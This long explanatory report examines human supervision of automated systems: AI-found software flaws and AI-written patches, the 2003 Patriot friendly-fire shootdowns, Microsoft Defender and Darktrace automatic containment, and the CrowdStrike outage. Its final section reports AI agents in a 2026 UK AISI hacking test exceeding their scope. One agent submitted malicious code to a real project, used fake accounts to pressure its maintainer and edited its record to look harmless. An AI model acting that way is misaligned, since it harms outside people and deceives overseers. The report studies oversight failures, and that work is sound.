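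Outsiders can check little of this. Until the disclosure period ends, Anthropic's ledger replaces the project's name and the details of the flaw with a hash, a digital fingerprint of the report. Readers can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not rewrite the report, but they cannot use it now to confirm that the flaw is real. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained about this secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026). He found "something fishy" in the data and objected to having to take the company's word for it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because it protects users until a flaw is fixed.

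Anthropic says that human reviewers at six outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge whether it is real and how severe it is, and write the report. The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. That figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it measures how often the AI found real bugs, not how often the reports were worth a maintainer's time. Anthropic states in its disclosure policy that its reports "generally" reflect findings that a human researcher has confirmed, but by November most of them no longer did.

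Some maintainers ask for AI reports that no human has checked. In October, Anthropic made this a regular service, described in its *OSS Scanner*. Projects that sign up get the reports straight after a scan. The service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

### Too much approval or too few maintainers

The queue builds up at two stages, review and reporting. The outside firms have reviewed about one candidate in six, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" its findings. Some flaws that the firms have confirmed remain unreported because nobody has had time to report them. Anthropic could shorten the queue by paying for more reviewers.

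The maintainers' queue is harder to shorten. As in alert triage, work is arriving faster than people can finish it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to write patches. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's total of findings rose by nearly 12,000, while the ledger's count of fixed flaws rose by 15. Part of the gap exists because many of the reports were recent, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already counted 2,096 reported flaws without a fix in September, so 15 is a poor result even for the older reports.

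Skipping the first check moves the work to the maintainers, as happened at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In early November its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, gave the results for 34 of Anthropic's reports. The project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. So 76% of the assessed reports were wrong, compared with 5.8% of the findings that outside firms reviewed. This is limited evidence because it comes from one project, and people have searched curl for flaws for years, so few easy ones remain. Still, someone at curl had to read all 25 assessed reports. Since 26 October the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports as ordinary public issues because it was receiving what it calls an "avalanche" of them, according to Cornelißen.

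Anthropic also lowered its totals in November after finding that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones. Some maintainers had evidently received more than one report of the same flaw, which a human check might have prevented.

Companies fixing their own code have moved much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. The comparison is rough, because those flaws may have been easier to fix and Anthropic sells the tool. But someone still has to accept each proposed fix, so the need for approval can't by itself explain the open-source backlog. Anthropic says the companies were faster because they were working on their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

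Better reports may also help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws that checks every finding and supplies evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of them now have a fix. Its average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's 7.5, so volume alone does not explain the difference in results. However, Cornelißen has a stake in his own method, and an average is a poor guide to projects such as curl, which received 45 reports from Anthropic.

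The backlog is therefore due more to a shortage of people who can judge and repair flaws than to the rule that they must approve each repair. Dropping the rule would clear the backlog only if AI-written patches were good enough to apply without human review.

### What automatic patching would risk

Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents a crash report and a triggering input for each of the 63 planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program still compiled, the input no longer triggered the flaw, and the project's own tests succeeded. Two experts then read the patches that had passed.

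The coding agent Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed the automatic checks, and the experts judged 20 of them (38%) to be wrong. The error rate was 46% (26 of 57) for a simpler agent, and 16% and 21% for two of the more accurate contest systems. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees to generate, much less than the person-week of work needed to check them.

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom, for instance by capping the number of times a loop could run instead of correcting the mistake that made it run forever. Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open. One patch made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error that none of the tests covered. Another introduced a memory leak.

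The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones are better at repairing code, so the error rate today is probably lower. Even at a 16% error rate, a project that merged 1,000 patches automatically would ship 160 wrong ones. An incomplete patch can be worse than none, because people think the flaw is fixed and stop looking. If updates also install automatically, a fault in one can stop many machines at once.

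A maintainer's approval is no guarantee either. The experts in the study had a week and were looking for errors, but a volunteer with 45 reports to read may behave more like the paid testers who let most of the planted dangerous commands through.

Stronger automatic tests can replace some human review. Shellphish, one of the contest teams, tested each patched program with unusual inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch, and none of its submitted patches was wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict filtering and to which flaws the team happened to patch. Such tests work best when a wrong patch makes the program crash. After this testing, a project might reasonably let software merge a one-line check on the size of an input. A person would still have to read a patch for the wolfSSL flaw, because a library that accepts a forged certificate keeps running normally.

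## The Patriot missile friendly-fire deaths of 2003

In alert triage and patching, people mostly approve actions before they happen. The best-documented failures of human-on-the-loop supervision come from air defence. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. British and American investigators examined both cases, although much of the American work remains classified.

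### How a Patriot battery comes to fire

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and its computer classifies the track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It bases the classification on the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An aircraft that doesn't answer could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

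Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the battery's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only when an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

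Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. By 2003 the operating protocol was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board's (2005) review of Patriot's performance in Iraq.

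### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

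The board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, and established several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending towards its base. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though its equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working.

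The Tornado's Mode 4 transponder had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The board inferred that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. If so, the missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than they seem to, since a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

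The board also judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew had no way of knowing that, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been correct.

The time available to the crew is uncertain. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on the human side of the system, puts it at less than ten seconds, but he may have been counting from a later moment than the board did. It is also unclear how far this was a failure of supervision, because the board describes a crew that chose to fire, which is closer to mistakenly approving an engagement than to failing to veto one.

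US Central Command, which ran the war, emphasized the transponder's role. Its investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, alongside the crew's training and the rules of engagement.

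### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone switched them back. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. This precaution was in place on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its findings (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*) and then released only a summary. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted copy of a news story, quotes from the summary. Two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The command centre ordered the targeted battery to launch status without following proper procedures, and two interceptors launched. Navy officials told White's father that White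 saw the launch and tried to evade the missiles, which destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. The summary does not explain the misidentification.

Hawley's account fills the gaps, partly by inference. He attributes the reports to electromagnetic interference, which created a track where there was no missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order amounted to a command to fire. The interceptors use their own seekers in the last stage of flight, and one of them found the F/A-18 while searching for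 the nonexistent missile.

Central Command's summary states that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to fire, but by Hawley's account nobody decided to. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, so the public record probably cannot show which account is right.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Hawley is surely right if the director had only the ten seconds that White had.

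### Why the people watching did not prevent it

Patriot did its main job well. Its batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

Over the same 30 days, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, two of which (18%) were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in that time, so wrongful shootdowns were very rare per flight, but someone deciding whether to fire needs to know what share of targets are friendly. The board points out that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at some point. If there were three million observations and the computer mistook one in a million for a missile, it would raise three false alarms beside the nine real ones.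 A quarter of all hostile symbols would then be wrong, even though a crew could watch for weeks without seeing a mistake.

The crews' checks were also less independent than they looked. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado confirmed the classification with an IFF query, but the computer had already classified the aircraft as a missile partly because it gave no IFF reply. In the second case, two batteries reported the same threat, which must have seemed like strong confirmation. If interference between radars created the track, both reports had the same cause.

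Hawley's main explanation is automation bias. The Army sent him to investigate in 2004, and his 2007 review describes a culture of "trusting the system without question", reinforced by training that was largely rote drills. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but crew training did not cover this. He based his diagnosis on documents, interviews and observation after the event. He had also warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, which gave him a reason to favour this explanation. Nobody tested whether the same crews would have held their fire with different training. In the Tornado's case, everything on the display agreed with the computer, so even a crew without automation bias might have fired.

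Attention is a separate problem. The general who commissioned Hawley's investigation asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had described this difficulty twenty years earlier. Designers automate what they can, leaving operators to do the remaining tasks and monitor the automated ones. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Without practice, operators also lose the skills they need to take over.

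A person can watch attentively and still lose track of what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in a 1995 experiment on what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or chooses options. Its help ranged from none, through advice and proposals that needed consent, to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well, though they had perceived the basic information about as well as the others. These effects were smaller under partial automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

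A laboratory navigation task is very different from operating a missile battery, but the result fits the situation of a Patriot crew, which has to work out what is in the sky in the same minute in which it must decide whether to fire. A naval crew faced a similar difficulty in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). His confusion may not have come from automation.

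Hawley wants operators with much deeper expertise. *Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk substantially, because the identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. It blames a development process that brought soldiers in only when the design was too costly to change. Its argument is persuasive for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew lacked facts that skill could not have supplied. Hawley's argument is stronger for the F/A-18, because a director who knew the system thoroughly would have been less likely to order launchers to ready while the batteries were in automatic mode.

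### What changed, and whether it worked

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so it remained unknown how much the rule had weakened missile defence.

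The Defense Science Board called for "more operator involvement and control", safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairs to Mode 4. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a control the Army added to the system. While it is on, the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. The control replaced the standby workaround and in effect moved the operator from on the loop to in the loop. The Army also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the computer's classifications.

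There is little evidence that all this worked. In a test of upgraded Patriot software that Hawley reported in 2007, friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The crews were badly prepared, so the test was not a fair trial of the software, but poor preparation was also part of the original problem. Hawley's team also worked with an operational unit to demonstrate training built around deliberate practice with expert instructors. He describes the results as positive but gives no figures. Units could afterwards acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important. In 2017, he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

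### The argument for supervising cyber defence

Some of these problems also occur in computer security. Security tools search large amounts of harmless activity for a few attacks, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. They also apply general rules to networks whose normal activity differs, much as Patriot applied worldwide missile criteria in a war with Iraq. An analyst who checks an alert only against the data that triggered it lacks independent confirmation, as did the Patriot crew that queried the Tornado's IFF.

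The biggest difference is that many security actions can be undone. An analyst can reconnect a wrongly isolated server, whereas a Patriot crew can change its mind only during the seconds the missile is in flight. Security teams also see false alarms every day and can learn from them, while a Patriot crew may never fire. The comparison is closer when an action or its effects are hard to undo, such as wiping a disk or causing an outage that delays a patient's treatment.

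Defence bodies have urged human-on-the-loop cyber defence mainly because of speed. The Defense Science Board gave this reason in a 2016 warning, which the Software Engineering Institute repeated. In 2005, the board wanted more human control over Patriot. The two positions are compatible because a needless shot at an aircraft kills people, while a needless disconnection usually wastes some hours of work.

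Hawley accepts a version of the speed argument even for missiles, because a large salvo could overwhelm operators who approve or second-guess every shot. Cowen and Williams, also writing about weapons, prefer approval ("management by consent") to supervision ("management by exception"). They argue that consent reduces automation bias by keeping the operator engaged, though they offer no experiment of their own. They exempt cases in which there is almost no time, which are the cases the 2016 argument is about.

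The speed argument shows that people are too slow to approve each action, but they may also be too slow to supervise by veto, since understanding an alert takes just as long in either case. A supervisor who is too slow to veto an action may still have time to reverse it.

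## Automatic containment of attacks, with humans able to reverse it

Some security products contain an attack first and leave staff to undo the action if it was a mistake. Microsoft Defender, a family of tools that protects devices, accounts, email and cloud applications, does this through a feature called automatic attack disruption. This is a human-on-the-loop design because Defender acts whether or not anyone responds.

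### How Defender decides to act

Microsoft says Defender joins related signals from different sources into a single incident, identifies which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and then contains them.

Each signal is weak evidence by itself. Suppose an employee's account signs in from an unfamiliar country, sets up a rule that hides emails from the bank, and then connects to 30 file servers in a minute. A holiday could explain the sign-in and a backup job could explain the connections, but few innocent explanations cover all three. Together they are stronger evidence only if they don't share an innocent cause. The two Patriot reports of a nonexistent missile may have shared a cause, and one administrator's maintenance work could produce several suspicious signals at once.

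Defender requires at least 99% confidence before it contains anything. Microsoft defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. It tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them, deploys them gradually, and has experts review the detectors' actions afterwards.

Defender can then take several actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other protected devices refuse to communicate with it |
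| Isolate a device | The device loses most network traffic but keeps its connection to the security services |
| Disable a user | The company's directory suspends the account |
| Contain a user | Protected devices refuse the account, which stays active in the directory |
| Contain an IP address | Protected devices block the address of a machine that Defender doesn't manage |

Isolation, the newest of these, was introduced as a preview in 2026. If a laptop is offline when Defender orders the isolation, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. An order given on Friday evening may therefore cut off an employee who opens the laptop on Monday morning.

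### Undoing an action, and exempting machines

Staff learn about an action mainly from the Defender portal, which marks the incident with an "Attack Disruption" tag and a yellow banner and labels the contained devices and suspended accounts. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the tag also appears in incident emails, but only subscribers receive them. An analyst who doesn't subscribe and isn't looking at the portal may not learn of a wrongful isolation until the people it cut off report it.

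The analyst can undo the action in a few clicks by selecting the device or account in the incident and choosing to release or enable it. She can also do this from the Action center, which lists everything that Defender and the staff have done. It takes longer to find out whether the attack was real, which she has to do first. If she has been busy elsewhere, she starts with little idea of what is going on, as the Patriot crews did.

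Isolation also has a time limit, so it ends even if nobody responds. This protects a company from an indefinite outage after a false alarm. But if the attack was real and nobody has removed the intruder, the intruder regains network access when isolation ends.

Other software can also undo an action. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a script could re-enable an account that Defender disabled during an attack. The action would then be reversed without anyone deciding to reverse it.

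A company can exempt particular user accounts, groups of devices and IP addresses from automatic attack disruption. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it weakens protection, and exempting a group of devices also turns off automated investigation for that group. An exemption may still be right for a hospital's drug-order server if someone is always available to respond to an attack on it. To turn the whole feature off, the company has to open a support case and explain why.

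Microsoft states that attack disruption can act without manual approval on devices set to "Semi - require approval for all folders", one of several automation levels for device groups. Remediation actions such as removing a malicious file do need a person's approval at this level, so an administrator could easily mistake it for a human-in-the-loop setting that covers every action. An administrator who chose it in order to approve every isolation would be supervising by veto without knowing it. Only the "no automated response" level exempts devices from attack disruption's automatic actions.

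### Speed and error rates

Microsoft illustrates isolation with an attack on a company called QNET, in which a malicious file tried to download a second program using a legitimate Windows tool. Defender isolated the device 128 seconds after the first high-severity alert, and the second program never arrived. According to CyberExperts' *128 seconds to disruption* (2026), Defender detected the activity at 09:23:20, started the isolation at 09:25:16 and finished it twelve seconds later, so most of the delay came before the isolation began.

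Microsoft picked QNET as a success story, but it reports a similar average of three minutes for Defender to disrupt ransomware. This is fast enough to stop the average criminal intruder from reaching a second system, but not the fastest ones. In the file server example, 12,000 files would be lost in three minutes, a third as many as when an analyst takes nine minutes to approve and carry out the isolation.

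The error rate is less certain. An earlier Microsoft post put the threshold for action above 99.99% confidence. If both figures measure the same thing, the difference is between one wrong detection in 10,000 and one in 100. The 99% figure is safer to plan with because it comes from the technical documentation, which defines it.

Precision doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses, so a detector that reacted only to the most obvious attacks could score very well. It also doesn't measure the disruption a response causes. If Defender correctly detects an attack and isolates a server that a hospital can't do without, the detection still counts as a success. Microsoft, which sells Defender, measured the speeds and the precision from its own customers' data.

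A low error rate also means that staff rarely see mistakes. If Defender intervenes at a company five times a year and is wrong 1% of the time, the company can expect one mistake in 20 years. Across 10,000 such companies, staff would face 500 mistakes a year, and nearly all of those mistakes would be handled by people who had never seen one. They would be in much the same position as a Patriot crew, except that they could practise by isolating a test machine and timing how long a colleague takes to notice and release it.

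### Products that let customers choose

Darktrace, a security company, sells a response tool with two modes. In Human Confirmation mode, the tool recommends an action and waits for a person to approve it. In autonomous mode, it acts by itself. Customers can restrict autonomous mode to certain times, devices or kinds of event, so a person can be in the loop for the payroll server and on the loop for office laptops.

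The tool learns how each device normally behaves, and its responses range from mild to drastic. It can block one kind of connection, such as outgoing file transfers. It can also restrict a device to what it or similar devices usually do, block all traffic, or quarantine the device entirely. In the file server example, holding the server to its usual behaviour would probably stop the ransomware from spreading to new machines, while the warehouse could keep reading its packing lists. But an intruder who uses only the server's usual connections can also carry on.

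Darktrace's *Stop the clock* describes an attack on a customer using confirmation mode. A device downloaded a file from an address that nobody in the organization had contacted before. The tool recommended blocking the connection but could not block it on its own in this mode, and the device contacted the address again. Darktrace argues that the autonomous mode would have stopped the download at once. That is plausible for this attack, but a company selling autonomous response has little reason to publish cases in which confirmation mode prevented a mistake.

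Many customers start with confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks, according to Darktrace. The motoring club AAA Washington says in Darktrace's *Keep the car running* that it began that way because it was "naturally risk-averse". A trial like this can show that the tool misunderstands a particular server, but a few weeks yield too few cases to show that errors are rare. If a tool makes *n* recommendations and all are right, one can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 50 correct recommendations, the error rate could still be as high as 6%. To match the 99% that Microsoft reports, a company would need about 300 recommendations, all correct.

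Companies that hire outsiders to respond to attacks face the same choice. Sophos, another security company, offers a "Collaborate" mode in which its staff investigate but take no action without the customer's consent (*More About Threat Response Mode*). The customer then needs someone available at all hours to give that consent.

A security team can set the mode by time of day, so that analysts approve actions during office hours and the tool acts alone at night, but then nobody is there at night to reverse a mistake. If the tool wrongly isolates the file server at 2 a.m. and the first analyst arrives at 9 a.m., the server is unavailable for seven hours. A night without staff is human-out-of-the-loop operation, even if the product has an undo button. Mild responses are therefore more useful at night than during the day, and drastic ones need someone on call.

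### How many systems one person can supervise

Autonomous operation frees an analyst to watch more systems. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as an estimate of the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

*fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction effort) + 1*

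Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time each intervention takes.

Suppose an analyst at a security provider watches several customers' networks. Each network runs by itself for 54 minutes before it needs her, and each intervention takes six minutes. Her fan-out, the number of networks she can handle, is 54 ÷ 6 + 1 = 10. After she finishes with one network, the other nine take her 54 minutes, and then the first needs her again.

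This is the most she could handle, because the schedule leaves her no idle time. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If keeping track of ten networks lengthens each intervention from six minutes to nine, the fan-out falls to seven. Making the robots more independent doesn't always raise the fan-out, because a more capable robot can take longer to instruct.

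The formula also assumes that the systems need attention one after another. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises it for this assumption and for ignoring false alarms. In their work on operators supervising several robots, Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots perform independent tasks.

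Security systems are not independent in this way. An attacker may use the same method on several companies in one night, or a faulty detection rule may mistake the same harmless program for ransomware everywhere. Suppose such a rule isolates the file servers on all ten networks at 2:00, and each customer's business starts to suffer at 2:10. Even if the analyst begins immediately, she reconnects the first server at 2:06, the second at 2:12, which is too late, and the tenth at 3:00. When every alarm comes at once, the number of systems she can save is the intervention window divided by the time per intervention, rounded down. Here, ten minutes divided by six gives one system instead of ten.

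A centre could find its real limit by experiment. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than she can handle and counting how many stay productive. A centre could likewise isolate several test servers at once and count how many an analyst restores in time.

A single command that reverses all ten isolations would avoid the limit, because the analyst would have to diagnose the fault only once. It would work only if every affected machine could still receive it.

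### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. CrowdStrike sends it files that describwhat to look for, so that it can detect new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

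Because large organisations use Falcon on important systems, the crashes delayed flights, forced hospitals to postpone procedures and disabled some emergency call centres. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

The timeline comes mainly from CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024):

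| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases a version of the sensor that contains a hidden fault |
| 5 March to 24 April | Four updates that use the new part of the sensor cause no trouble |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike sends out the update that triggers the fault |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the update |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces an automated repair |
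| 29 July | About 99% of Windows sensors are back online |

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 input fields defined for this type of update and the 20 that the sensor supplied. Earlier updates and tests had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor had never read it. The July update required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its 20-entry list in memory and crashed. Because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

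The program CrowdStrike used to check each update before release also expected 21 fields, so it passed the file. The sensor had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike also sent the file to every customer at once. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2024) that CrowdStrike sent 10 to 12 such updates a day and that AI had not made the decision to release this one.

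Human approval of each update would probably not have helped. The file had passed its checks and four similar updates had worked, so an approver reviewing a dozen files that day would have had no reason to refuse it. Loading the file on a few real machines first would have exposed the fault quickly, because a machine that loaded it crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of communication between programs.

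People did supervise the release, and they reversed it in 78 minutes. This protected every computer that was switched off or disconnected during that time. It did not help machines that had already crashed, because they could not stay running long enough to download the corrected file. Someone had to go to each one, restart it, delete the faulty file and restart it again. CrowdStrike later supplied a USB stick that deleted the file automatically, and finally a repair that needed no visit. Meyers told the hearing that most of the recovery came after that repair became available. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that Microsoft suggested wiping some machines and reinstalling the system as a possible fix.

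Manual repair has the same limit as the analyst with ten networks. If a company's 20 technicians must visit 10,000 crashed computers and each visit takes 15 minutes, the job takes 125 hours, or more than five days without a break. The intervention window for an airline's check-in desks is much shorter.

The outage was not a mistaken containment, and Defender's isolation avoids this failure because an isolated device stays connected to the security services and can still receive the command to release it. But the comparison shows that if on-the-loop supervision relies on reversal, the action must leave open the channel people would use to undo it. People must also be able to undo as many actions as the system can take at once, before the harm is done. A company can test both in advance by isolating a few dozen machines and releasing them.

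### Staged release and customer control

CrowdStrike corrected the field count and added the missing checks within weeks. The larger change was to release these files in stages. A new file now goes first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to customers who volunteered as early adopters, and then to everyone else. Between stages, the company waits and looks for crashes or a jump in false alarms.

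Staged release limits how many machines a mistake can reach before people notice it. It works best for faults that appear quickly. By contrast, a detection rule that misclassifies finance teams' quarter-end archiving as ransomware could pass every stage mid-quarter, then isolate servers at thousands of companies on the same night.

CrowdStrike also worked on the channel for reversal. Its *One Year Later* (2025) describes a sensor that recognises when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switches it into safe mode without human help, along with tools for repairing machines that the normal channel can't reach. If these measures work as described, they matter more than the corrected field count, because they would also help with faults nobody has anticipated.

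Customers now have more control over CrowdStrike's updates. Before the outage, they could keep the sensor software one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would discover any problems first. This setting did not cover the files that CrowdStrike sent several times a day, so customers who stayed on an older version still received the faulty file. They had less control than they may have believed, and the same would be true of an administrator who relied on Defender's "Semi" setting. Customers can now set separate schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or keep a system on a fixed version of the files. Meyers told the hearing that CrowdStrike cannot override their choice, even for an urgent threat.

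Meyers also pointed out that a system that receives updates late lacks the newest information about attacks. At 10 to 12 updates a day, a critical server that receives them two days late is 20 to 24 updates behind. The delay is probably worth it for a machine that is hard to repair and well protected in other ways, but probably not for an office laptop used to open email attachments all day.

The evidence for these improvements comes largely from CrowdStrike itself, although it hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* questions whether the industry has learned much. It argues that security companies save money by neglecting reliability while their customers bear most of the losses, and that such failures will continue until the law makes the companies liable for gross negligence.

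## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task by running commands, writing code and using websites. It can attempt almost anything its computer and network connection allow, whereas a Patriot battery can only fire or hold fire, and Defender picks from a short list of containment actions. In 2026 several agents went beyond what their operators had intended. The best-documented case happened in a British government security test.

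### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that looks for dangerous abilities in advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of the challenge.

The agents had permission to attack machines in the simulated network. They could also use the open internet, which AISI had left on so that they could download tools. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block harmful hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. In the most serious run, the instructions put the agent's own part of the network, a support network and a logging server off limits. AISI did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it had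 not thought such instructions necessary. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions.

In ten runs, agents took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called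 the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Nobody at AISI was watching the agents' actions in real time. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, so noticing them took up to three days, while understanding, deciding and acting took an hour in total. The design was human-on-the-loop on paper because AISI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it operated as human-out-of-the-loop until the alert.

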